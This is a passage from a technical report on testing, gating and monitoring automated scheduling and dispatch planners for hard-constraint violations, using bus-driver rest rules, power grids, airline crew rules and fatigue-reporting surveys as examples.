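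An operator can still use this result to rule out voltage violations above 0.35 for any demand in the range. But 0.35 is about a third of the normal voltage, and the researchers say this ceiling may need to fall further before wide use. The result was stronger on the 57-point grid, where the ceiling for line overloads fell to zero. The new training took 42% longer on the largest grid and made supply match demand less closely at individual loads.

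None of these power studies tested rules that link one period to the next. Giraud and colleagues leave such rules, including limits on how fast a power station can change its output, to future work. A minimum rest period is also such a rule, because it depends on when the previous shift ended.

### Search without access to the program

A depot that buys its planner from a vendor may have neither the equations nor the weights. A tester can still submit a demand, score the resulting plan, and use the score to choose the next demand. Hill climbing makes small changes to the demand and keeps those that increase the violation. Simulated annealing sometimes also accepts changes that reduce the violation, which helps it escape a local maximum.

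Adaptive stress testing, developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, applies this idea to a sequence of events. A learning algorithm chooses the disturbances in a simulation step by step. It receives a large reward if the system fails and loses points for unlikely disturbances, so it looks for the most probable route to a failure. The score for each disturbance is usually the logarithm of the probability the simulator assigns to it.

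Suppose the probability that one of the depot's rested drivers is absent is one in 50, and the probability of a railway closure that adds two shifts is one in 1,000. Their scores are −3.9 and −6.9. With 8 typed instead of 11, either event alone leads to a breach, so adaptive stress testing would select the absence because it has the higher score. A search for the largest violation would select the closure, which leaves two drivers short of rest instead of one. The absence is probably the more useful result for the depot, since it is 20 times as likely.

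This kind of search cannot prove that it has found the worst case, and it may have no useful signal to follow. In the five-node network, if a hill climber starts with a demand of 60 units from node 1 to node 3, the gap is zero and stays at zero after small changes. The scores therefore do not show which way to move, even though the worst case is only ten units away.

Namyar and colleagues compared MetaOpt with random search, hill climbing and simulated annealing on two networks. MetaOpt found gaps 1.7 to 17 times as large as those found by the next best method, while the others improved only slightly even after many hours. The comparison did not include adaptive stress testing, which might have done better, although it depends on scores in the same way.

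A tester can sometimes give the search a better signal. At the depot, the shortest rest drops straight from 16 hours to eight, but the number of rested drivers left over falls by one at a time, so the search can use it to detect when a breach is near. This number also provided the levels for splitting.

### Are the demands realistic?

An operator might dismiss these results because an optimiser can combine extremes that never occur together. The power studies are open to this criticism. Giraud and colleagues generated training examples in which loads tended to rise and fall together, but they calculated their ceilings over every combination in the range, including cases where one town uses its maximum while its neighbour uses 60%.

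Namyar and colleagues tested the objection. Real traffic is mostly local, and most pairs of nodes exchange none, so they allowed large demands only between nodes at most four links apart. On the largest network, the share of pairs with any traffic fell from 54% to 12%, but the gap for demand pinning fell only from 33.9% to 33.4%. The heuristic's weakness therefore did not depend on implausibly widespread traffic. However, the researchers did not show that Microsoft had ever encountered such a demand, and unlike importance sampling, adversarial search does not estimate how often one would occur.

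Limits on the input can matter more in other problems. MetaOpt found a set of 20 items that a version of first fit, which packs the largest items first, put into eight containers when six were enough. When item sizes had to be multiples of 5% instead of 1%, the worst case used seven containers.

The tester can restrict demand in several ways, each of which may exclude a real danger.

| Restriction | Example at the depot | What it costs |
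|---|---|---|
| A range for each quantity | Four to eight early shifts | Extremes can still coincide, and a ninth shift is never tested |
| A limit on unusual conditions | At most three at once | Failures that need four stay hidden |
| A relationship between quantities | Extra shifts only when the railway closes | The tester needs to know the relationship, and the solver may take longer |
| Closeness to a recorded day | At most two changes to a day last year | Gaps in the records carry over |
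| A minimum probability | Nothing rarer than once in 20 years | The result depends on uncertain probabilities |

Limiting how many conditions can be unusual at once can make the search small enough to finish without an optimiser. Ten conditions with three levels each have 59,049 combinations, but only 1,161 of these have at most three conditions away from their normal level. Testing those at the Suita planner's speed would take a little over two days. The search would miss a failure like the one at NATS, which needed six conditions.

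Venzke and colleagues excluded loads above 100% because the grid often had no legal plan at those loads. This limit is reasonable for measuring a network's mistakes, but it leaves out the shortages in which an operator most needs to know what the planner will do.

The tester can also look for the smallest change to an ordinary day that causes a violation. At the depot with the wrong rest period, that change is one absence. A manager might dismiss a day with eight shifts and two absences as unrealistic, but she could hardly say the same of one absence.

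### After the first fix

Fixing the case the search found may barely reduce the worst-case loss. In the five-node network, an engineer could lower the threshold from 50 to 49. Demand pinning would then handle the original example perfectly, because the 50-unit demand would go to the optimiser. But pinning a demand of 49 units would still lose 98 units, compared with 100 before.

Adding a second planner can also help less than expected. Demand pinning does badly when distant nodes exchange small demands, and POP does badly when large demands on the same link fall into the same group. Namyar and colleagues expected that running both and keeping the better plan would greatly reduce the gap. On the largest network, the gap shrank by only 6% because MetaOpt found demands with both features.

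The tester has to repeat the search after every repair. If the new search finds nothing, the strength of that result depends on the method. A hill climber may have got stuck at a local optimum. An exact search that runs to completion can show that no violation exists, but only for the stated range of demand and the version of the planner tested. If an operator retrains the planner's network, its weights change and the old proof no longer applies.

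## Can an illegal plan be stopped before it is released?

Testing and search cannot cover every kind of day, so an operator can also check every plan before staff see it. At this release gate, an independent checker (a program that doesn't use the planner's code) tests the plan against every hard constraint. If the plan passes, the operator publishes it. If it fails, the gate sends it to a repair program, a fallback (a slower or simpler way of making a plan) or a person, and then checks the replacement the same way.

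### Checking a roster

The bus depot's rest check takes four steps for each driver:

1. List the driver's shifts in order, including the last one before this roster and the next one after it, if known.
2. Convert all start and finish times to universal time, so that clock changes don't matter.
3. Subtract each finish time from the next start time.
4. If any result is less than 11 hours, report the driver, the two shifts and the missing time.

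If the planner's programmer typed 8 instead of 11 for the minimum hours of rest, the checker will find the eight-hour rests on the morning with eight early shifts and reject the roster, even if nobody tested a day like that.

Checking a roster is far easier than finding one. If all twelve drivers work every day for a week, checking their rest periods takes 84 subtractions. If six of them work early and six late, there are 924 ways to divide them each day and about 6 × 10²⁰ ways over the week. A good planner examines a tiny fraction of these, but the search can still be slow. The planner in *Bi-Objective Receding-Horizon Scheduling of Nurses and Hospital Service Robots* (2026) scheduled only one day at a time, yet every run in the larger tests reached the time limit.

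The gate has to check every hard constraint, because an empty roster would pass the check on rest time. If the gate itself crashes, the safe choice is to treat the plan as rejected. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a Swedish railway system that worked this way. Two programs controlled the signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs' results differed. Trains can wait at a red signal, but a depot that rejects tomorrow's roster at 22:00 has to find another within nine hours.

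### Projecting a plan onto the rules

Some learned planners correct their own output, so that fewer plans fail at the gate. Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025), in *Πnet*, added a final layer to a neural network that replaces its raw output with the nearest legal plan:

y = the legal plan z that minimises ‖z − y_raw‖²

For example, suppose two power stations must together produce 100 megawatts. Station A can produce up to 60 and station B up to 100. If the network outputs 50 for A and 40 for B, the total is 10 short. The nearest legal plan adds five to each, giving 55 and 45.

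In larger problems, the layer finds this point by alternating between satisfying the equations, such as total output equals demand, and satisfying the limits, such as each station's maximum. Because it stops after a fixed number of rounds, the result may slightly exceed a limit, though it satisfies the equations. Grontas and colleagues accepted violations of up to 0.001 in their tests and report that Πnet stayed well within this. A minimum rest period is a limit, so the resulting plan could slightly violate it.

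The method assumes that every input has at least one legal plan and that its legal plans form a convex set, but the second assumption is not true of rosters. *HardNet++* (2026) extends projection to some curved constraints, but its output only approaches a legal plan as the number of steps grows, and even this requires further assumptions.

Projection can also make a plan worse. According to *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026), researchers know less about this loss of quality when a projection layer changes the network's output substantially. Large changes seem most likely when demand is unusual, because the network's first proposal may then be far from legal.

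### What FALCON guarantees

Repair can also work on plans made of whole items, such as routes. *Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, which uses a language model to write solutions to planning problems. While the model writes, FALCON masks any symbol that would break the required format, so the model cannot leave a bracket open or name a customer who doesn't exist. The routes it writes can still visit a customer twice or overload a vehicle.

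A repair program then corrects these errors. For deliveries, it deletes repeated customers, inserts missing ones where they add the least distance, and splits any overloaded route in two. When a traveller must collect prizes within a distance limit, it removes the stops with the smallest prizes relative to the distance they add. If the route is still too long, the program returns an empty route.

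FALCON produced a legal solution to every test problem in seven problem types, even with a single attempt at each. Without the repair program, only 94% of single-vehicle tours and 85% of multi-vehicle delivery plans were legal. Repair lengthened tours only slightly, from an average of 0.89% longer than the reference solution to 0.92% longer.

The paper's figures for LLMCoSolver, an earlier system without repair, suggest that asking the model again whenever a plan fails would not achieve the same result. On one type of graph problem, 83% of its single attempts were legal, but it still had no legal answer for 6% of the problems after eight attempts. If every attempt at every problem had the same independent chance of success, all eight would fail on fewer than one problem in a million. Some problems are evidently much harder for the model than others, and repeating the request helps least on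 those.

Liu and colleagues prove that FALCON's solutions are always legal, but the proof assumes a repair program that turns any output into a legal solution. The theorem follows immediately from that assumption, so the main task is writing such a program for each problem. This is fairly easy for the seven problems. Any order of cities is a valid tour, an empty route meets any distance limit, and the delivery problem allows as many vehicles as necessary. None of the seven has delivery deadlines or rest rules.

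If the depot may leave shifts uncovered, it could write a repair program with the same guarantee. The program would take drivers off any shift before which they had rested for less than 11 hours, then offer the empty shifts to rested drivers. Removing a shift never shortens anyone's rest. But if the depot must cover every shift, no repair program can succeed on a morning with eight shifts and six rested drivers. Even when a legal plan exists, finding one may be as hard as solving the original problem, as it is for a single vehicle with time windows.

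### A planner that measures its own error

A legal plan can still be a very expensive one, and the checker won't notice. Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, deal with cost by training two neural networks. One predicts how much each power station should produce. The other predicts prices, from which the program calculates a lower bound on the cost of any legal plan. The program then does the following:

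1. Predict a plan and a bound.
2. Calculate the gap, which is the cost of the plan minus the bound, divided by the bound.
3. If the gap is within the user's limit, return the plan.
4. Otherwise, solve the problem with a conventional solver.

The two stations from the earlier example show why the bound is valid. Station A charges $20 per megawatt-hour and station B charges $50. At an electricity price of $49, the 100 megawatts that customers need are worth $4,900 an hour. Station A can make a profit of at most $29 on each of its 60 megawatts, or $1,740 in total, and station B cannot make a profit. The cost of any plan is the value of the electricity minus the stations' profits, so no plan can cost less than 4,900 − 1,740 = $3,160.

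If the first network predicts 59 megawatts from A and 41 from B, the plan costs $3,230. That is $70, or 2.2%, above the bound of $3,160, so a user with a 2% limit would send the problem to the solver. The best plan uses all 60 megawatts from A and costs $3,200, so the predicted plan costs less than 1% more than the best one. With a price of $49.80, the bound would be $3,192 and the gap 1.2%, and the program would accept the plan. A poor price estimate can therefore send a good plan to the solver, but it cannot cause the program to accept a bad one.

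Klamkin and colleagues tested the method on 240,000 cases for each of three European grids. The table shows how many times faster the method was than the conventional solver alone. They had trained these networks for a limit of 1%.

| Connection points in the grid | Solver alone | Speed-up, 0.5% limit | Speed-up, 1% limit | Speed-up, 2% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,354 | 91 seconds | 1.9 | 1,783 | 2,164 |
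| 2,869 | 200 seconds | 50 | 388 | 1,799 |
| 9,241 | 711 seconds | 64 | 925 | 1,113 |

At the 2% limit, the method was more than 1,000 times as fast on all three grids. On the largest grid, it took about 0.64 seconds, almost exactly as long as the networks alone, so the solver must have handled very few cases. The comparison somewhat favours the networks because it leaves out their training, which took 70 minutes for that grid. An operator would need to run about six batches of this size to make up that time.

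The certificate covers only cost. To keep plans legal, the program first limits each station's prediction to what the station can produce, then adjusts the total to match demand. If the total is too low, it raises each prediction by the same fraction of that station's spare capacity. For example, if the predictions are 50 megawatts for A and 40 for B, A can produce 10 more and B 60 more. The total is 10 megawatts short and the stations have 70 to spare, so the program raises each prediction by one-seventh of the station's spare capacity, to about 51.4 for A and 48.6 for B.

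Klamkin and colleagues assume that a legal plan always exists. If customers needed 170 megawatts and the two stations could produce only 160, the same formula would move each station eight-sevenths of the way to its maximum. Station A would have to produce about 61.4 megawatts and station B about 108.6, which would match demand but exceed what the stations can produce. A projection layer that always satisfies the equations would fail in the same way. A separate check of each station's limits would catch both errors.

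The program also treats transmission line limits as soft constraints with a very large penalty. If a better plan could avoid an overload, the penalty would normally make the gap too large, and the case would go to the solver. If every plan overloads a line, the solver can't avoid the overload either. An operator that considers line limits hard needs to check them separately.

### When too many plans need the fallback

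The method saves more time when fewer cases go to the solver. With a 0.5% limit, it was less than twice as fast as the solver alone on the smallest grid. Klamkin and colleagues drew their test and training cases in the same way, so the results don't show how many cases would go to the solver under unfamiliar demand.

A delivery company might plan 10,000 routes overnight with a learned planner and fall back on an exact solver that takes 30 seconds per route. If the gate rejects 1% of the plans, the solver needs 50 minutes. If a snowstorm raises the rejection rate to 40%, it needs more than 33 hours.

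With two hours until the vans leave, one computer can replan 240 routes, or 2.4% of the total. The company would need 17 computers to replan 40% in time. If the snow also made each problem take three times as long to solve, the company would need 50. The rejections come together because the same storm affects every route, so an average rejection rate of 1% over the year is little help in working out how many computers the company needs.

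Comair's paper backup had the same weakness. It helped in a short power cut but could not support a full day's flights. *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns that fallbacks can cause more problems than they fix, and that the effects of a bad one may take years to appear. A company can look for such problems earlier by deliberately rejecting 40% of the plans in a trial and timing the whole process.

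The company can also prepare a simpler fallback for cases that the solver cannot reach in time. A program that drops deliveries until each route is legal would be enough, if the company sends the most urgent routes to the solver first. When the gate rejects plans because of cost, the operator can also raise the cost limit. Raising it from 0.5% to 2% on the smallest European grid would have removed nearly all the solver's work, and the plans would have been slightly more expensive but still legal. Relaxing the rest check, however, would release illegal rosters.

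### When planner and checker make the same mistake

A checker cannot catch a mistake that it shares with the planner. Butler and Finelli argued against assuming that separately written programs fail independently, citing an experiment by Knight and Leveson. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from one specification and did not discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

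The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, the versions' individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such tests. Eight versions failed together on two of the tests.

Using programmers from different places did not prevent shared failures. A version from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and one from the University of California failed on all of the same inputs. If their failures had been independent, they would probably never have failed together. The two versions may have given different wrong answers, in which case comparing their outputs would still have detected a problem.

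Several students had misunderstood the geometry. When checking whether three points lay on a line, more than one student allowed for an angle of 180 degrees but not zero, or the reverse. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they say that some supporters of multiple versions misrepresented their work. The two had concluded only that the method might be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it was useless.

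AI coding agents now make extra versions of a program easy to produce. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), which revisits the Knight and Leveson experiment with 23 language models, finds that groups of versions are more reliable on average than single programs. This supports having a second program, but doesn't justify assuming that it fails independently. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that most studies of AI-written code measure whether programs are correct or look different, not whether they fail on the same inputs.

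A roster checker has an easier task than a second planner, because it doesn't have to search for a plan. It can avoid faults in the search, but it can still apply the wrong rule. At a bus depot, for example, the programmers who wrote the planner and the checker might both count rest from the scheduled end of a shift, although the driver still has to park the bus and hand in the takings. The checker would then approve a roster that gives drivers too little rest.

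The depot can reduce this risk by having someone else write the checker from the original rule, without seeing the planner's code. A person who knows the rule should also work out several examples by hand, including rests just above and just below the limit. The two programs should get their data from different places if possible, because even a correctly written checker gives the wrong answer if both use the same outdated list of finishing times.

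A checker can also be too strict. If its programmer overlooks an exception to a rule, the checker will reject legal plans, perhaps hundreds on the first day the exception applies. Managers might then switch off the checker so that they can release any plan at all.

### When no legal plan exists

On the morning with eight early shifts, the depot is two rested drivers short, and checking or repairing the plan cannot supply them. The depot can leave work undone, use reserves it arranged in advance, or have someone relax a rule.

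Leaving two shifts uncovered keeps every driver rested, and the planner can choose the routes with the fewest passengers. Some of the work may only need to be delayed. Drivers who finished at 23:00 have had 11 hours of rest by 10:00, so the depot could run two of the buses three hours late. Delays work less well in a hospital, where a ward cannot go without nurses until mid-morning. Cancelling a flight can create new problems for an airline, because it leaves the aircraft and crew in the wrong city.

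Reserve drivers prevent the shortage, but the depot has to pay them even on days when it doesn't need them. If a standby driver costs $150 a day, two cost $109,500 a year. If the depot would otherwise be two drivers short on two mornings a year, the reserves cover four shifts at about $27,000 each. A bus company might prefer to cancel those shifts, but an airline might not, because one missing crew can disrupt several later flights. IndiGo increased its reserves after its rosters failed.

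The number of standby drivers needed depends heavily on whether absences occur together. If each of the six rested drivers is sick one morning in 50, independently of the others, two or more are sick on only about two mornings a year, so one standby driver is nearly always enough. This calculation doesn't hold during a flu outbreak, when drivers tend to be sick at the same time. Standby drivers also need enough rest, so the planner has to keep them off the late shift the night before.

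Relaxing the rest rule keeps all the buses running but shifts the risk to the drivers, their passengers and other road users. A program should not make that choice itself by weighing the rule against other goals. The gate can show a manager the alternatives, such as cancelling two routes or giving two named drivers only eight hours of rest. If she approves the shorter rest, the system should record her name, the reason, the drivers affected and when the exception ends. Without this record, an approved exception looks the same as an unauthorised change like those the regulator found at Air India.

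The person also needs the authority to relax the particular rule. The regulator, not the airline's schedulers, exempted IndiGo from the night-duty limits. The depot's 11-hour rest minimum is company policy, so the depot manager may be able to make an exception. But she cannot waive the European directive's requirement that travelling transport workers get adequate rest, so she would still have to decide whether eight hours is enough for a driver who finished at 23:00.

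## How do operators detect violations after release?

The release gate checks a roster before anyone works it, so it cannot catch a violation caused by a bus that comes back late the next evening. It also misses violations of any rule that the checker's programmer misread. An operator can find these violations only afterwards, and only if the depot has kept the right records.

### What to record

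Suppose an auditor discovers in March that a driver started at 07:00 on 14 January after only eight hours of rest. Someone may have entered the minimum rest in the planner as 8 hours instead of 11, or the planner may have used an old list of finishing times. A supervisor may have swapped two drivers by phone. Or the roster may have been legal, but the driver's bus came back late. The auditor needs several records to tell these causes apart.

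| Record | What the auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The inputs exactly as the planner received them | Whether it had the right finishing times |
| The versions of the program, its settings and its rules | Whether the minimum was 8 or 11 that day, and whether an exemption applied |
| The solver's status and the checker's result | Whether the planner ran out of time, and whether the roster passed the gate |
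| The published roster and every later version | Which shifts the depot assigned to the driver |
| Manual changes, with a name, a time and a reason | Whether a person created the short rest |
| The hours each driver actually worked | Whether a delay created it |

A programmer who has the inputs and the old version of the program can rerun the planner to see whether it repeats the mistake. This doesn't always work, because a planner that stops at a time limit may get less far on a busy computer, and one that makes random choices will make different ones unless the depot also kept the random seed (the number that starts the sequence of random choices).

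*Commission Regulation (EU) No 83/2014* (2014), as originally adopted, requires airlines in the EU to keep some of these records for 24 months: each crew member's flight times, duty periods and rest periods, and reports on extended duties and reduced rests. The list does not include the planner's inputs or version, so an airline could comply fully and still be unable to work out why its software produced a bad roster. Two years is also a short period for detecting rare failures. A planner that breaks a rule on average one day in 1,000 has a 48% chance of running for 730 days without a violation.

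### Planned hours and worked hours

A program that compares only planned hours with the rest rule will miss violations caused by delays. Suppose a driver is due to finish at 19:30 and start again at 07:00, which gives 11 and a half hours of rest. If roadworks delay the bus and the driver signs off at 20:15, the rest falls to 10 hours and 45 minutes, 15 minutes less than the required 11 hours.

The Civil Aviation Authority of Malaysia's *Pilot-in-Command's Discretion Report* (2026) is a form that records when the last duty ended, the rest earned, the earliest time the next duty could start, when it actually started, and the difference between those two times. For the bus driver, the earliest start is 07:15 and the actual start is 07:00, a reduction of 15 minutes. If the depot calculates this when the driver signs off at 20:15, rather than at the end of the month, it can still prevent the breach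 by moving the morning shift to 07:15 or giving it to someone else.

Checking only worked hours can miss the planner's faults. If the planner gives a driver too little rest and a supervisor swaps the shift, the worked hours are legal. The depot should check both rostered and worked hours and count the violations separately. Short rests that were already on the roster suggest a fault in the planner or its inputs. A rise in rests that were legal on the roster but too short in practice suggests that the timetable allows too little time for delays.

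Detecting violations also requires accurate records of the hours worked. Some timesheets come pre-filled with the planned times, and a tired driver at the end of a shift may sign without correcting them. If recorded and planned finishing times match to the minute on nearly every day, the most likely explanation is that nobody is recording the actual times.

### Demand unlike past records

Depot staff can often tell that a day is unusual before the planner runs, for instance when the railway announces a closure. The simplest check compares each input with its past range, but this misses days when ordinary values combine in an unusual way.

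Suppose a bus company usually has more rested drivers on days with more early shifts, because it schedules extra staff for busy days. Let a be the number of standard deviations by which today's shifts exceed the average, b the same for rested drivers, and r the correlation between them. The Mahalanobis distance d, a standard measure of how unusual a combination is, is given by

d² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

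With r = 0.8, a day on which shifts and rested drivers are both 1.5 standard deviations above average has a d² of 2.5. If shifts are 1.5 above average and rested drivers 1.5 below, d² is 22.5. A range check would treat the two days alike. If both quantities followed a bell curve, the chance of a distance at least as large would be e^(−d²/2), or about 29% for the busy but well-staffed day and one in 77,000 for the day short of rested drivers.

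The one-in-77,000 figure shouldn't be taken literally, since real demand rarely follows a bell curve so far from the average. The distance is more useful for ranking days. A depot might ask a person to review any roster for a day more unusual than the ten most unusual in its records, or run the planner early for those days to leave time for a fallback. Most of these warnings will be false alarms, because even the faulty planner in the earlier example handled 80% of unusual days. The distance also covers only the quantities somebody chose to measure. Before the crash, Comair could have monitored flights, crews and weather without noticing the monthly transaction count.

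### Shrinking slack

If the chance of a violation is p on each day, the average wait W until the first one satisfies

W = 1 + (1 − p)W

because the depot always waits through the first day and, with probability 1 − p, is then back where it started. The solution is W = 1/p. At a rate of 0.001 a day, the wait averages 1,000 days, or more than two and a half years.

Slack changes sooner than the violation count and gives the depot far more data. Suppose the twelve drivers have 360 rests a month, 95% of which normally exceed the minimum by at least two hours. That is 342 rests, give or take about four. If a new timetable reduces the share to 90%, the number falls by 18, to 324. That drop is more than four times the normal variation, so the manager would very probably notice it in the first month, before anyone had worked an illegal shift.

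This is somewhat optimistic, because one traffic jam delays several drivers at once. If rests were shortened six at a time, the normal variation would be about ten, and a drop of 18 in one month could be chance. After four months, which is still much less than 1,000 days, the shortfall would be 72 against a variation of about 20, which is hard to dismiss as chance.

A fall in slack may also be deliberate, since an optimiser can save money by using it up. The manager should still know about it, because the same delays will now cause more breaches. EASA's *FAQ n.47598*, guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency, tells airlines to build enough margin into schedules that captains are not expected to stretch the limits routinely.

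Monitoring hours of rest gives operators no warning of some faults before the first breach, such as a minimum rest entered as 8 hours instead of 11. A better measure for these faults is the number of rested drivers left over after the early shifts are filled, which can fall gradually over months. It is also a useful signal in adversarial search. A depot that used to have three spare drivers and now has none has lost its whole margin, even though every rest on its roster may still look generous.

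### More fallbacks and overrides

An override is a person's decision to change or accept something the planner or the gate would not. The UK CAA's guidance, *AMC1 ORO.FTL.205(f) Flight Duty Period (FDP)*, says airlines should regularly review the flight sequences on which captains used overrides to extend a duty or cut a rest, to find inconsistencies in their rostering. Under the guidance, captains should seldom need such overrides at the airline's own bases, where standby crews ought to be available.

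EU law also limits how often flight duties may overrun. An airline must change a schedule or its crew arrangements if more than 33% of the flight duties in that schedule exceed the maximum length during a season. A duty flown once a day for 210 days could overrun 69 times without exceeding this limit, so an airline that wants an early warning has to set a lower limit of its own.

Operators that make more plans can detect a rise in rejections sooner. A delivery company that normally rejects 1% of 10,000 routes a night will see about 100 rejections, give or take ten, so a jump to 150 means something has changed. The depot makes only one roster a day and might go months between rejections. It also needs to know why each roster was rejected, since the cause may be a faulty planner, an overly strict checker or a real shortage of drivers. A sudden drop in rejections is also worth investigating,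 because someone may have switched the gate off.

### A chart for rare events

Monthly percentages work badly for events that happen only a few times a year, because most months have none. A time-between-events chart instead records how long a fixed number of events takes to occur and raises an alarm if that time is too short.

At the depot, the event could be a "tight" day, when at least one driver's rest exceeds the minimum by less than an hour. Suppose one day in 50 is normally tight. The depot counts the days until the third tight day, raises an alarm if the count is 30 or less, and then starts again from zero.

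At the normal rate, three tight days take 150 days on average, and the chance that they all fall within 30 days is about 2.2%, so a false alarm comes about once every 150/0.022 days, or 19 years. If a change in staffing makes one day in ten tight, three tight days take 30 days on average, and the chance that they fall within 30 days rises to 59%. The average time to an alarm is then 30/0.59, or about 51 days. If the same change also raised the violation rate to 0.001 a day, the depot would wait 1,000 days on average for its first violation, about 20 times as long as for the alarm.

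The chart would not be useful for the violations themselves, because at that rate three violations would take 3,000 days to occur. The depot should investigate each violation as it happens and use the chart to track a more common event that tends to precede them.

The false-alarm figure assumes that tight days are independent. A week of roadworks could produce three tight days in a row and immediately set off the alarm. The manager can count each run of tight days as one event, although she may still want the alarm to alert her to roadworks.

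### Shadow running and staged release

Air India found its breaches in a review after it had changed software. An operator can look for breaches before switching by shadow running, in which the new planner makes a roster from each day's live inputs while staff work the old planner's roster. The checker tests both rosters. The new planner's mistakes then harm no one, and the live inputs include missing records and late corrections that a tester might not think to simulate.

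While the old planner is still in charge, nobody works the new planner's rosters, so their consequences never appear. Even if the new planner's Monday roster would have used up all the rested drivers, it plans Tuesday from the position that the old planner's roster left. A staged release addresses this by putting the new planner in charge of one depot first, with the old planner ready to take over, and adding other depots later.

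The season of the trial matters more than its length. In the earlier example, one day in 200 is unusual and the faulty planner fails on 20% of those days. Suppose 90% of the unusual days fall in the three months of winter. A 90-day trial would then have about a 28% chance of exposing the fault in winter, but only about a 1.2% chance in the quiet part of the year. Even a winter trial would probably miss the fault.

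Adding depots to a trial provides more days of experience but not necessarily more unusual conditions, because ten depots in one city all get the same snowstorm. A company that has to run its trial in spring can add some of the difficult test days described earlier to the shadow planner's inputs, and keep the old planner running until the new one has been through a winter. IndiGo's operations collapsed about a month after the second phase of India's new duty rules took effect, so a few weeks of normal service under new conditions offer little reassurance.

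### Random and targeted audits

A program can check every planned and recorded rest period against the rule. Auditors are more useful for checking what the program cannot, such as whether a driver who signed off at 20:00 was still parking a bus at 20:30. They can compare timesheets with vehicle tracking or the depot's door records, but this is slow, so they have to choose which days to examine.

Suppose a company has 20 depots, each with a hidden breach on one day in 1,000, always on an unusual day. Over a year, the company has 7,300 depot-days, of which about 37 are unusual and about seven contain a breach. If auditors can examine 73 depot-days and pick them at random, they have about a 7% chance of finding any breach. If they examine every unusual depot-day instead, they will find all seven breaches in about half the time.

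Auditors should also check some days chosen at random. Targeted audits find only the violations somebody suspected, and a supervisor who knows which days attract auditors can be more careful with the paperwork then. The company also can't estimate its overall breach rate from a targeted sample alone. Seven breaches in 37 audited days is a rate of 19%, but the rate across all days is 0.1%. To combine the two kinds of audit into one estimate, the auditors have to weight each audited day by the inverse of its probability of being chosen, as in importance sampling.

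### Reports from pilots and doctors

US airlines must report long overruns to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A captain and the airline may together extend a duty by up to two hours if something unforeseen happens before take-off, according to an FAA presentation. Under *14 C.F.R. § 117.19*, the airline has 10 days to report any duty that exceeds the normal maximum by more than 30 minutes, and must describe the circumstances. If the circumstances were within its control, it must also explain how it will prevent a repeat.

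The phrase "within its control" is open to interpretation. FAA's *Title 14 CFR Part 117 Flight Duty Period and Flight Time Limitation* (2026), a notice to inspectors, gives the extreme example of an airline that failed to foresee a storm because it didn't check the weather forecast. The FAA decides such cases, and the airline must take corrective action within 30 days of the extended duty. Inspectors may ask for evidence that the action reduced the number of extensions. However, they don't have to enter a report in the FAA's tracking system if it needs no follow-up, so a slow rise in unremarkable extensions could be hard to see there.

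Under the EU rule, ORO.FTL.205, if something unforeseen happens after the crew has reported for work, the captain may extend the duty by up to two hours (three with extra pilots on board) or shorten the following rest to no less than 10 hours. The captain must consult the crew first and report the decision to the airline. The airline has to pass the report to the authority only if the change exceeds one hour, and then within 28 days. A captain could therefore cut a 12-hour rest by 50 minutes every week without the authority receiving a report. An American airline would also have to report a 45-minute extension that a European airline would not.

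Some European airlines must also run a fatigue risk management system, depending on how they schedule their crews. The airline continuously looks for causes of fatigue, acts on them and checks whether the action worked. In principle, this can detect a roster that is legal but exhausting, which a rule check would miss.

Hospital doctors in England have a similar procedure called exception reporting, introduced with the 2016 contract for junior doctors (now called resident doctors). Doctors report when their hours differ from their work schedule, and can receive pay or time off for the extra work. This gives them a financial reason to report, which many pilots lack. A guardian of safe working hours, appointed by the hospital trust, oversees the reports and can fine some breaches, including when a required 11-hour rest is cut to less than eight hours.

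### Why staff don't report

All these procedures depend on people being willing to use them. The best recent evidence that many are not is a survey for the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions. According to AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (2026), the consultancy Baines Simmons analysed answers collected from about 7,200 pilots in 32 countries between 4 August and 7 September 2026. When too tired or otherwise unfit to fly, 37.2% said they report it and 24.2% said they fly without reporting it. Another 16.8% prefer to call in sick, according to Antena 3's *Aproape un sfert dintre piloții europeni zboară deși sunt prea obosiți*. These pilots don't fly, but the airline's figures don't include their fatigue.

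More than eight in ten pilots know how to report fatigue, but only 11.9% trust their airline's system and 11.3% think their reports have led to real improvements, according to Blick's *Plus de 75% des pilotes européens disent se sont déjà endormis* (2026). Pilots' reasons for not reporting fatigue differ by country. Сега's *Над 75% от европейските пилоти са заспивали неволно по време на полет* (2026) reports that 75.1% of pilots at Irish airlines fear a bad reaction from management, compared with 16.3% at Dutch ones. At Finnish airlines, 43.8% mention losing pay.

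A practice alleged in a US lawsuit could also deter pilots from reporting fatigue. A pilots' union alleges that Horizon Air makes pilots who report fatigue at their home base travel to another city as passengers before they can rest (Ewing, 2026, *Teamsters Sue Horizon Air Over Pilot Rest Rules*). The union filed the case in October 2026, during a long contract dispute.

Tired or angry pilots may have been more likely to answer the survey, and a pilots' association has an interest in the result. Swiss airlines supplied 771 pilots in 2023 but 97 in 2026, and because Switzerland had been among the better-rated countries, the drop could make Europe look slightly worse. The survey pools countries with fewer than 100 respondents and doesn't identify airlines. The head of Baines Simmons said that it records pilots' experience and doesn't measure safety directly. Pilots can also be exhausted on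 a legal roster, so none of these percentages measures how often rules were broken.

Still, the result means that the number of reports is an unreliable signal of how many events occurred. Suppose an airline has 50 reportable events in a year and staff report 40% of them. The next year it has 100 events, but staff report only 20% because meetings with managers have discouraged them, so the airline receives 20 reports in both years. A rise in reports can be just as misleading if it follows a campaign that makes staff feel safer about reporting.

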